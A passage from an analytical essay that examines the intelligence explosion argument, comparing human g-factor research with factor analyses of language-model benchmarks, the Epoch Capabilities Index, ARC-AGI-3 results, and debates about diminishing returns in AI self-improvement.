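Even if Spearman's model were true, nobody could calculate a person's g exactly from test scores. For example, four noise-free scores give four equations with five unknowns (g and the four specific abilities). The philosopher Kent Johnson (2014), in *Realism and Uncertainty of Unobservable Common Causes in Factor Analysis*, treats factor analysis as an example of how evidence can fail to determine which theory is true.

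### What happens when one ability rises

In the intelligence explosion argument, designers raise G deliberately, so it matters which other abilities rise as a result. Correlations between people's abilities aren't enough to determine this. Suppose that two tests correlate at 0.5, and we select people who score two standard deviations above average on one of them. (For IQ, one standard deviation is 15 points.) These people will score about one standard deviation above average on the other test. But if we take average people and coach them until they do equally well on the first test, we can't predict from the correlation how they will do on the second.

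The models of Spearman, Thomson and van der Maas can all produce correlations of about 0.5, but they imply different effects of an intervention. The table assumes that all the tests have the same standard deviation.

| Model | Intervention | Gain on another test for each point gained on the first |
|---|---|---|
| General factor | Raise g | 1 |
| General factor | Improve only the ability specific to the first test | 0 |
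| Sampling, with each test using half the elements | Improve every element that the first test uses by the same amount | ½ |
| Mutualism, with 16 abilities and M = 0.05 | Raise K for one ability before it develops | ⅙ |

In the mutualism example, raising one person's K for a single ability from 3 to 4 raises that ability by 1.14 and each of the other fifteen by 0.19. The abilities do help one another, but changing one affects the others only a third as much as the correlation might suggest.

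Van der Maas and colleagues warn that training people's processing speed or working memory may not raise their general intelligence, even though both correlate highly with g. This prediction comes from their model rather than a trial, but the reasoning is sound. An ability can have a high loading on g because it influences many others or because many others influence it. In their simulations, the ability with the strongest influence on the rest had the highest loading. When they reversed every influence, the same ability still had the highest loading, although it was now the one that the others influenced most. Training that ability would improve many others in the first case but hardly any in the second.

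Abilities can also correlate even if training one has no effect on the others. Shalizi imagines verbal, spatial and problem-solving abilities that depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes, and that can only be trained separately. They might still correlate, because good nutrition, health and schooling tend to benefit all three. The general factor would then measure the quality of a child's environment.

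IQ scores rose by roughly one standard deviation per generation over the twentieth century, a change known as the Flynn effect. Van der Maas and colleagues note that the gains differ between subtests and that the pattern of correlations seems to change over time. The uneven gains alone do not prove that something other than g has risen, since a rise in g would raise scores most on the tests with the highest g loadings. But a changing pattern of correlations is a reason not to assume that abilities that correlate within one generation will still correlate as scores rise.

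The Flynn effect resembles Chalmers's series in that each generation scores higher than the one that produced it, but none of its proposed causes requires higher-scoring parents to be better at producing higher-scoring children. These causes include better nutrition, smaller families, more education, more complex environments and better test-taking strategies. Flynn and the economist William Dickens did propose a feedback process, in which people with higher IQs find or create more stimulating environments, which raise their IQs further. This could explain how small initial advantages become large ones, but it concerns people's effects on their own development.

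### From people to machines

A factor describes how the members of a population differ, and it can change with the population. Hernández-Orallo notes that g might be higher or lower for another group of people or another set of tasks. In Shalizi's random example with five tests, restricting the sample to people who scored above 120 on one test reduced its correlation with another from 0.241 to 0.017. Real data show a similar effect. The psychologist J. P. Guilford reported that up to a quarter of the correlations between diverse tests were not reliably different from zero, but his subjects were mostly university students. According to Dalliard, a later analysis that corrected for their narrow range of ability and other distortions found only positive correlations.

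If the general factor were weaker at high levels of ability, that would weaken the case for extending it to superintelligence. Some studies have found stronger correlations between test scores among people with low IQs, but van der Maas and colleagues report that others have not replicated this consistently. None of these studies can show what happens beyond the human range.

The correlations between a machine's abilities might also be quite different from those between ours. The mutualism simulations give everyone the same values of M, on the assumption that human minds develop in broadly the same way. A machine that learns by another method might have other values, and some of its abilities might compete for resources instead of helping one another. Factor analysis will produce a leading factor for almost anything with correlated features. When Shalizi applied a related method to car models,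 the leading component was roughly the size of the car, which is useful for comparing cars but is not evidence about other machines. Finding out whether AI systems have a general factor of their own requires data on AI systems.

Human IQ scores span a narrow range for the explosion argument. Psychologists set the average IQ at 100, and an IQ mainly describes a person's rank among other people. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 30,000 scores above 160 and one in a billion above 190. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, which matches no rank among all the people who have ever lived. A test could contain harder questions, but we could not use human data to convert a machine's answers into an IQ.

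The g factor also lacks the ratio scale that premise (i) requires. Factor scores usually average zero, so about half of all people have a negative g, while Chalmers's G must be positive. Van der Maas and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in borrowing their equations from biology. Biologists can count the animals in a population, but psychologists have no natural unit for a cognitive process and have to use test scores.

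### What g could contribute to the thesis

The human evidence supports the claim that one measure can be informative about many different abilities. This is true even if Thomson or van der Maas is right about the causes, because a summary can be useful for prediction without corresponding to any single thing in the brain. So if G only had to indicate which of two people was likely to do better at a wide range of mental tasks, g would be a reasonable choice.

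Strict tracking is more demanding, because it requires that a system with more G always have proportionately more H. If a test has a loading of 0.5 on g and scores follow the bell curve, a person whose g is one standard deviation lower than another's will still do better on the test about a third of the time. With a loading of 0.8, this happens about one time in six. Loose tracking allows such exceptions at ordinary levels, since it requires only that a sufficiently high G guarantee any given level of H. Human data are compatible with loose tracking but can't establish it, because no human has a g far beyond the range in which exceptions are common.

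Research on g does not address the other half of the thesis, which concerns the capacity to create systems with more G. People with more g are probably better at AI research on average, as they are at many other kinds of mental work. But this would only make skill in AI research one more H that correlates with g. It wouldn't show that the best machine a person could build has more g than the person, or that a person with more g could build a proportionately better one. Thorstad's view that Turing was a better designer than many people more intelligent than he was is consistent with what is known about g, since a correlation allows many exceptions.

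To test this half of the thesis on humans, researchers would have to compare the best systems that people with different levels of g could build, and measure those systems on the same scale as their builders. An IQ test measures only the builders, and g does not provide that scale because it is a factor for human populations.

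## Whether one general factor explains the differences between AI systems

The human g factor describes differences between people, so it can't show whether the abilities of machines are correlated. Language models allow a more direct test, because researchers have given hundreds of them the same benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and can analyse the scores much as psychologists analyse people's. Researchers usually find a large general factor, but what it measures is much less clear, because models differ in size, age and training, each of which affects many scores at once.

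### Factor studies of language models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyses scores from HELM, a large collection of language tasks. The models had between 410 million and 530 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) uses the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking made up mostly of models that anyone can download. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) covers models that developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), a post by Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI, covers newer benchmarks and the leading commercial models.

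| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Three factors with 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | General factor with 65.6% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | First component with nearly 80%, first three with about 97% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 or later | First component with about half |

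The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a first component accounts for more of the variance than a general factor would in the same data. The studies also disagree about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found separate factors for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text), and concluded that language models' capabilities are not monolithic. Ilić and Gignac started from a theory of human intelligence with four broad abilities under a general one, but it did not fit the data, and they ended up with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading. *ADELE technical blog*, a commentary on AI evaluation, takes this conflict as a sign that the data do not yet meet the conditions for such an analysis, such as having tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

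The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the three factors found by Burnell and colleagues correlate with one another. Comprehension correlates at 0.43 with language modelling and at 0.51 with reasoning. The product of these numbers is 0.22, which is also the correlation between language modelling and reasoning. In Spearman's theory, this would happen if comprehension were itself the general factor. But the match is weak evidence for that, because the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly and, with only 29 AI systems in the sample, the correlation between language modelling and reasoning could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.14 and 0.53.

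The correlations between Ilić and Gignac's tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One reason they give is that models' scores contain less random error. Their tests had a typical reliability of 0.97 (1 means no random error), while they put the reliability of human tests in practice at about 0.75 to 0.80. Dividing each average correlation by the reliability estimates what it would be without random error. The result is 0.75 for the models and, assuming a reliability of 0.8, 0.56 to 0.63 for people. Random error therefore accounts for some of the difference but probably not all of it.

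The sample size of 591 is also a little misleading, because many of the models on the leaderboard are modified versions of a few originals and so are not independent of one another. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates by comparing the models' names and parameter counts, but two models with different names may still derive from the same original.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index is calculated

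The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) goes a step further and gives every model a single score. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare students who took different papers. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

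- C_m is the capability of the model.
- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark, i.e. the capability at which a model scores 50%.
- α_b is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.

A model whose capability is one unit above a benchmark's difficulty scores 73% if the slope is 1 and 95% if the slope is 3.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They used the values of C, D and α that best fit these scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared, because the scores of other models that have taken benchmarks from both sets show which benchmarks are harder. They left out models with three scores or fewer, since these do little to connect the benchmarks.

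The scores do not determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65. For its published index, Epoch AI stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI has also published scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 and, in September 2026, 167 for GPT-6 Astra.

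GPT-5 thus has 66% more capability than GPT-4 on the first scale and 19% more on the second, although both scales fit the data equally well. Strict tracking has no definite meaning for such an index because it compares ratios of G. Differences are more informative. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7. We could turn these odds into a ratio scale, much as chess ratings can be turned into strengths, but the ratios would depend on the benchmark. With a slope of 3, the same unit multiplies the odds by 20.

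The formula also assumes that one number describes everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues chose this assumption for simplicity and say it is "of course not the case". If all the slopes are positive, the formula implies that a more capable model does better on every benchmark, and that a capable enough model can reach any score below 100%. The index therefore assumes loose tracking for every ability that the benchmarks measure, so only the accuracy of its predictions can count as evidence for loose tracking.

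### How well the index predicts

To test the formula, Ho and colleagues repeatedly withheld a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance in the withheld scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. This is a good result for such a simple formula, but some of the accuracy comes from differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Someone who knew nothing about the models could still predict that most would do better on an easy benchmark than on a very hard one. The test also withheld single scores at random, so it shows that the index can fill gaps in a table, but not that it would predict performance on a new kind of task.

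The comparison with METR's time horizons is a harder test, because the horizons were not among the scores used to calculate capability. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models with a known horizon and tested it on the others. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accounted for 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. A few benchmarks did better than the combined capability index, including the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath at 97%, but they covered so few models that a high figure is easy to get. Two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveBench, predicted the horizons less accurately than assigning the average to every model. Combining many benchmarks therefore seems to capture something that most single benchmarks miss.

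On the fitted line, each additional unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by about 40, so the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies it by about 48. But the line gives each model a single horizon, just as the formula gives it a single capability, so the line can't represent a model that can work for hours on software but only for minutes on tasks that involve images.

Some models do have uneven profiles of this kind. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the index predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

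Epoch AI's post finds a similar pattern in the second component of its data. Models score highly on it if they are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but relatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The post calls this component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude. The five lowest-scoring models were all from OpenAI. The component was only borderline significant. The analysis also filled in missing scores using those of similar models, which may make the models look more uniform than they are.

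Dhar and colleagues report a larger exception. Models that did better on ARC-AGI, Chollet's earlier series of abstract puzzle benchmarks, did not reliably do better on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from a text. The researchers conclude that puzzle benchmarks predict general competence poorly. This is compatible with the index's success, because an average over many benchmarks can predict well even if some of them predict badly.

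Conclusions drawn from the ECI may also hold under a different index. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, replaced the ECI with an index from Artificial Analysis, and two of its main results kept their direction. This suggests that the two indices rank models similarly, at least when the gaps between models are large.

### Size and date as shared causes

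If larger models are better at everything, model size alone will make benchmark scores correlate. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family of models with the same training method, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned that computation into capability. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of model size correlated at 0.70 with comprehension, 0.51 with reasoning and 0.49 with language modelling.

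Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, controlled for model size. He took models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark that includes logic puzzles and questions about movies, and found an average correlation of 0.64 between tasks. He then predicted each score from the model's number of parameters and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell to 0.48, and a few pairs of tasks became slightly negatively correlated.

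A drop of this size is about what one would expect. Suppose that size accounts for 31% of the variance on every task, which is near the middle of the range that Kearns reports (12% to 52%). Two tasks would then correlate at 0.31 even if size were all they had in common. With an actual correlation of 0.64, the correlation after controlling for size is

(0.64 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31) = 0.48.

So size explains part of the general factor in these data, but a fairly strong correlation remains. That correlation need not reflect a general ability. The number of parameters doesn't measure how much text a model was trained on or how good the text was, and either could raise many scores at once.

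Kearns makes a stronger claim, that the general factors in earlier studies are largely stand-ins for size. In an ordinary factor analysis of his data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When he controlled for size and also applied a transformation that stretches the differences between scores near 0% and 100%, he found three factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%. But the transformation without size gave nearly the same result (41%, 37% and 14%), which suggests that the change of scale split the factor, not the control for size. Size also accounted for less than half the variance of the dominant factor. The result still makes it hard to count the abilities of language models, because the count depends on how one scales the scores.

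Other evidence also suggests that the index measures more than the computation used to train a model. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, and that better algorithms and data would have raised it by about 0.3 units a year even if training compute had stayed the same. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. If it is roughly right, about half the progress came from something other than additional compute.

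Release date is another shared cause. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so benchmarks whose results span a long period will correlate highly even if current models differ in their strengths. An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that each benchmark score is the sum of a model's general level, with a standard deviation of 1, and an independent specific ability, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Any two benchmarks then correlate at

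1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

If we look only at models from the same few months, whose general levels have a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is

0.09/(0.09 + 0.25) = 0.26.

The only change in the models' abilities is that the general differences are now small. In Ho and colleagues' data, the ten most capable models were similarly close, within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were more than one unit apart. An index that easily separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 may therefore be a poor guide to which of two current models is better at a given job.

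This matters for the intelligence explosion argument because each machine in the series has to be compared with its immediate creator. If the steps are small, like the 10% steps in the earlier examples, specific strengths may easily outweigh the general difference between a machine and its creator, even though the fiftieth machine is better than the first at nearly everything.

### Similar benchmarks and training for the test

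A general factor could also arise because the benchmarks resemble one another, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its weight without adding any questions. However, for 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If each category measured a separate ability, the second figure should be much lower. The estimated rate of progress was also fairly stable when Ho and colleagues dropped benchmarks at random; it was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year.

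All of these benchmarks consist of tasks that someone can present on a computer and score. A factor common to them provides little evidence about abilities that no benchmark measures.

Developers may also train their models for the tests. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing benchmarks whose results the leading developers publish with benchmarks whose results they do not. Models appeared only 0.12 units more capable on the first group, which is less than three months of progress at the average rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is some evidence against widespread gaming of particular benchmarks, but weaker evidence against training for kinds of task. A developer who buys thousands of programming exercises will improve a model's score on every programming benchmark, including those whose results the developer does not publish.

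### Deep and contingent generality

Epoch AI's post distinguishes two explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and developers must work on each separately. They do all of this work because customers want models that can do many things, so the scores still rise together.

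Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The post treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on programming did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialised training data may be stronger evidence. But the post notes that training on such data might also improve performance elsewhere, and early language models improved at many tasks just by learning to predict ordinary text.

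Like the models of human intelligence in the previous section, the two worlds differ in what happens when someone improves one ability. In the deep world, the second half of the generality thesis would be close to true, because G would be the underlying ability and the Hs would follow from it. In the contingent world, the index would still summarize existing models well, but each H would rise only as long as someone worked on it.

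A series of AI systems designed by AI systems might not meet that condition. Human developers respond to customers who want help with law, medicine and software. Machines whose only aim was to build better AI designers would have less reason to maintain other abilities, and in the contingent world those abilities could stagnate.

Burnell and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50). The tuned models also differed from the others in age and developer, so tuning may not explain these differences. Still, tuning a model to answer questions could plausibly make it worse at predicting ordinary text, and Burnell and colleagues warn that a change that improves one ability may impair others.

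### ARC-AGI-3

Epoch AI's post suggests distinguishing the two worlds by finding an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to such a benchmark. It consists of small interactive games whose rules the player must discover without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, says people can solve all the games. When the Foundation released it in March 2026, the best score by a leading AI model was 0.5%, although such models were already doing very well on difficult science questions.

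The low scores in March turned out to be temporary. Using its standard software for comparing models, the Foundation reported a score of 30% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. If AI systems had stayed at the March level, this would have been a clear failure of breadth.

What ended the delay is less clear. The formula behind the ECI allows for sudden improvements, because scores on a very difficult benchmark stay near zero until capability approaches the difficulty and then rise quickly. However, the rise on ARC-AGI-3 seems too fast for that explanation alone. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% multiplies the odds of success by about 330. At a rate of 0.55 units a year, this would take about three and a half years on a benchmark with a slope of 3. To fit it into six months, the slope would have to be about 21, which would mean that almost all the games were equally difficult.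 This calculation is rough because it treats the published score as a simple percentage of correct answers. There was no comparable leap in general capability, as the index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, less than the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Something more specific probably improved as well. Developers may have trained their models on similar games after the benchmark attracted attention, or the models may have become better at keeping track of long sequences of moves. The Foundation also tested GPT-6 Astra with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing a model's context, and the score rose to 99.9%. This suggests that memory, in a broad sense, was a large part of what still limited the model.

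A delay of any length is compatible with loose tracking. But this case doesn't show that general capability was enough by itself. If AI systems succeeded at the games only because developers worked on those games, this is an example of contingent generality in which progress came quickly.

ARC-AGI-3 also shows why a scale for models may not extend to people. In March, people were far better than any model at the games, while models were better than most people at specialist science questions. A single capability number would have to be higher for people to explain the first result and higher for models to explain the second, and no choice of difficulties or positive slopes can resolve that contradiction. The index can still compare models with one another, but it can't show when AI passed the human level.

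### Whether the factor weakens in more capable systems

Spearman reported that human test scores correlate less strongly in more able groups, though this finding is disputed. In one comparison, the correlations averaged 0.78 in a low-ability group and 0.47 in a normal-ability group. If this "law of diminishing returns" also held for machines, a general factor found in today's systems might weaken as the systems improved.

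Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns*, looked for the effect in two populations of artificial agents: programs entered in a 2015 competition for playing a variety of video games, and very simple programs acting in artificial worlds whose cells change according to fixed rules. The correlations were not weaker among the more able agents in either population. The results also did not clearly support the opposite law, that generality grows with ability, and Hernández-Orallo called for more experiments.

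These agents were far simpler than language models, so the results are only a weak reason to expect the factor to persist. He also discusses why test scores may correlate less strongly in more able groups of people. Their scores may span a narrower range, or they may find the tests too easy. In one experiment that gave harder problems to the more able group, the difference in correlation disappeared. Researchers who study language models face the same difficulty, because the best models score close to 100% on older benchmarks. A low correlation between two such benchmarks would show only that they no longer distinguish the models.

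### Systems built by a different method

Nearly all the language models in these studies use the same neural network design, the transformer, and learned from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. This text covers law, cooking, chemistry and programming, so a model that learns more from it is likely to improve in all these fields. The general factor may therefore partly reflect the range of subjects people have written about.

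Within this population, the factor has supported some successful forecasts. Ruan and colleagues fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and used them to predict how 30 stronger ones would perform on complex tasks, including some on which abilities had seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In May 2024 they also published predictions for future models, and in September they found that these had held up well for 20 new models, including one with 405 billion parameters. This is better evidence than a correlation among existing models, because the new models did not exist when the predictions were published. But most of them were larger or better-trained versions of the same kind of system.

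The introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was a bigger change. Extrapolating the trend up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities, and every model that set a new record after that date was a reasoning model. The index could still place them on the same scale as older models, so one general factor seems to have kept explaining the differences between models despite a substantial change in training. According to Ho and colleagues, however, the rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024.

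An AI system that designed its successors might change much more than that. It might use less human text, replace one large network with many specialised parts, or train a system by trial and error in a narrow field where success is easy to measure. The program AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. If we added a hundred such programs to the data, each for a different game, the general factor would shrink even though the language models had not changed.

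Chalmers suggests restricting the argument to one type of system, which avoids this problem. If that type is transformers trained on human text, the evidence for a general factor is reasonably good. But every successor must then be of the same type, and the series may not continue for long if the largest improvements come from abandoning it. Allowing successors of any type gives the series more ways to continue, but the correlations among present models are then no longer direct evidence about what those successors will be able to do.

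## Whether a more capable system is better at building AI systems

The benchmarks behind the general factor test whether a model can answer science questions or repair software, but not how good a model it could build. Premise (i) of the formal argument requires G to strictly track G′, the highest G that a system could give to a machine it builds. If this requirement fails badly enough, G levels off early in the series of machines, no matter how well it predicts other abilities.

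### Chalmers's reasons to expect proportionate gains

Chalmers rests much of his case on his comparison of Turing with an average person. Thorstad also objects that the example covers only one moment in the history of computing. The proportionality thesis has to hold through a long series of machines, and one moment doesn't show how returns change later. Turing's time was also unusually favourable, because nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Thorstad grants that a young field may bring constant or even increasing returns for a while. He can therefore accept everything Chalmers says about Turing and still expect returns to fall later, so the example gives the thesis very little support.

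Chalmers's other reason is that designs can vary in so many ways that small improvements are unlikely to run out. If a system has ten features, and each independently has a one-half chance of allowing an improvement, the chance that none of them does is 1 in 1,024. In a mature design, however, engineers have already looked for improvements to every feature, so the chance that a given feature allows another is probably much less than one half.

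If small improvements run out, the series depends on leaps to quite different designs. AI research has had such leaps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses AI in its own research, gives the transformer as an example, but adds that such ideas arrive years apart. Chalmers told McDermott that he expects systems to keep finding better methods because they will be more intelligent. That may be true, but it comes close to restating the proportionality thesis and gives no independent reason to believe it.

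### How steeply returns diminish

Chalmers's example of diminishing returns levels off at only 21% above the starting level because the gains shrink steeply, and each gain is half the previous one. The table shows the results when the first gain is still 10% but later gains shrink at other rates.

| Each percentage gain as a fraction of the one before | Final level of G (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.21 |
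| 0.9 | 2.65 |
| 0.97 | 26 |
| 0.99 | About 17,000 |
| 1 | No limit |

With a fraction of 0.99, strict tracking is false, because every machine improves on itself by a smaller factor than its creator did. G still passes 100 in the sixty-fifth generation, compared with the forty-ninth if every gain is 10%. With a fraction of 0.97, G never gets much beyond 25.

Evidence that returns diminish is therefore not enough to refute the argument, even if they never stop diminishing. But its defenders need to rule out a decline of as little as 3% per generation, and no historical record of research is likely to be precise enough for that.

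### Yudkowsky on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats proportionality as a question about how large a return an AI gets from each round of investment. The AI can invest cognitive work in faster computers, more computing power or better algorithms, and these allow it to do more cognitive work.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi and his colleagues started in Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron. When k is below 1, the reaction dies down, and when k is above 1, it grows exponentially. (The fractions in the table play roughly the same role for percentage gains.) He then describes three views of AI by analogy:

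- If k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles out. On this view, most problems require exponentially more computation for each further step, so w units of work improve a system by only log(w). With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work bring an improvement of 3. Reinvesting that improvement raises the result to log(1,003), or 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing.
- If k is slightly above 1, AI research resembles the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Machines gradually take over more of the work and growth speeds up, but no single system races ahead.
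- If k is well above 1, the first AI that can profitably reinvest its own work improves very quickly, by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware.

Yudkowsky defends the last view with evidence from human evolution. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He argues that substantial gains in cognitive performance therefore did not require exponentially more natural selection. He calls this short version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified" but thinks a more careful analysis leads to roughly the same conclusion.

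The designer in this example is natural selection, which did not become more intelligent as brains improved. The evidence is therefore about how quickly building better brains gets harder, not whether better designers make better designs. It supports Yudkowsky indirectly, since returns should rise if designers improve while the problem stays about equally hard. But it covers only brains up to our own, and some of the gains in performance may have come from culture rather than from the brain itself.

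His other argument is that an AI could improve its own hardware and algorithms, which people have never been able to do. Agriculture, science and computers each made later inventions easier, but nobody could use them to enlarge human brains, speed up neurons or improve the brain's basic algorithms. Yudkowsky therefore expects an AI to improve much faster than humanity has. This is a good reason to think that past economic growth may be a poor guide to how fast AI would improve. It does not provide a value for k, because the improvements available to an AI might still be small or require a lot of resources.

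The argument also suggests where the superteacher parody goes wrong. A teacher has to work with the brains that pupils already have, and Chalmers notes that the limits of those brains may inevitably lead to diminishing returns. He adds that people know how to train ordinary teachers, but no simple extension of these methods obviously produces a superteacher. AI designers can give the next system more memory, faster hardware or a different way of learning, which removes one cause of diminishing returns. Other causes may remain. For example, good ideas for such changes could become scarce.

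### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad thinks new ideas will become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the fish that are easy to catch go first. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

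Thorstad's example closest to AI is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the doublings continued only because companies devoted far more labour and capital to them. Thorstad concludes that the problem itself causes the decline, so giving the problem to machines would not remove the decline. Research also slows down partly because a large stock of existing knowledge is hard to master, and he accepts that machines would be better at this than people.

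These figures give a rough estimate of how quickly chip research became harder. If transistor counts doubled every two years, they doubled 21.5 times in the period. If research productivity fell at a steady rate, each doubling took about 14% more research effort than the one before, because 1.144 to the power of 21.5 is about 18. AI systems that did this research and ran on the chips they were improving could keep up the pace without additional resources if each doubling made them at least 14% more productive as researchers.

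How likely this is depends on how much a designer gains from better chips. Thorstad's evidence that exponential growth in computing power often brings only linear gains suggests that the benefit may be small. If research productivity starts at 5 and rises by 1 with each doubling of computing power, it grows by 20%, then 17%, then 14%, then 12.5%, and from that point on the machines fall behind the rising difficulty. But if productivity rose by 20% every time, they would stay ahead indefinitely, even though each doubling was harder than the last. Better designers can offset harder problems, but the Moore's law figures measure only how much harder the problem became.

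Thorstad also mentions scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, training data and computing power. He says even the leading versions imply less than proportionate growth in intelligence. This conclusion depends on using prediction error as the measure of intelligence, and another measure might lead to a different conclusion. The formulas also describe only what a model gains from more resources, so they don't show what a better designer could do with the same resources.

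Chalmers's definition of G′ also contains no deadline. If a machine needs 14% more work than its creator did to make an equally large improvement, it can still make it, so G′ has not fallen. Each generation takes longer, but the series continues. Thorstad's evidence contradicts premise (i) only if we give every generation the same fixed amount of time and resources, or if improvements eventually become impossible rather than just slow. Some limit seems reasonable, since otherwise we would have to credit a system with everything it might discover in a million years. But then whether premise (i) is true depends partly on where we set the limit.

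Thorstad grants that diminishing productivity may not greatly hinder research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. He objects to the claim that growth could continue over many orders of magnitude, because even a small decline in each cycle would compound. He and Chalmers therefore disagree mainly about the later machines in the series, about which there is no direct evidence.

### Benthall on the tasks that matter

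In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2015) looks for limits in particular tasks. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, but Benthall points out that an intelligence explosion requires improvement only in the domains that contribute to improving intelligence. A machine that was hopeless at diplomacy or music could still take part in an explosion. But if the machine couldn't improve at a single indispensable task, that could prevent the explosion, even if it were superb at everything else.

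He starts from Bostrom's model, in which

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. If optimisation power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall observes that recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence, for example because a system makes the easiest improvements first. If optimisation power and recalcitrance both rise linearly with intelligence, intelligence eventually grows by about the same amount in each period.

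Suppose each generation adds 0.1 to a G that starts at 1. The gains are 10%, 9.1%, 8.3% and so on. G still grows without limit, but it takes 990 generations to reach 100, instead of the 49 it would take at a constant 10%. Benthall reasonably declines to call this an explosion. As he notes, though, Bostrom provides no unit of intelligence, so "linear" growth has no definite meaning without a scale.

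Benthall therefore turns to a more specific ability, prediction, which he considers part of improving in any domain. He assumes a system that predicts by Bayes's rule, i.e. by starting with a probability for each hypothesis and adjusting it in the light of the data. Such a system could improve in four ways:

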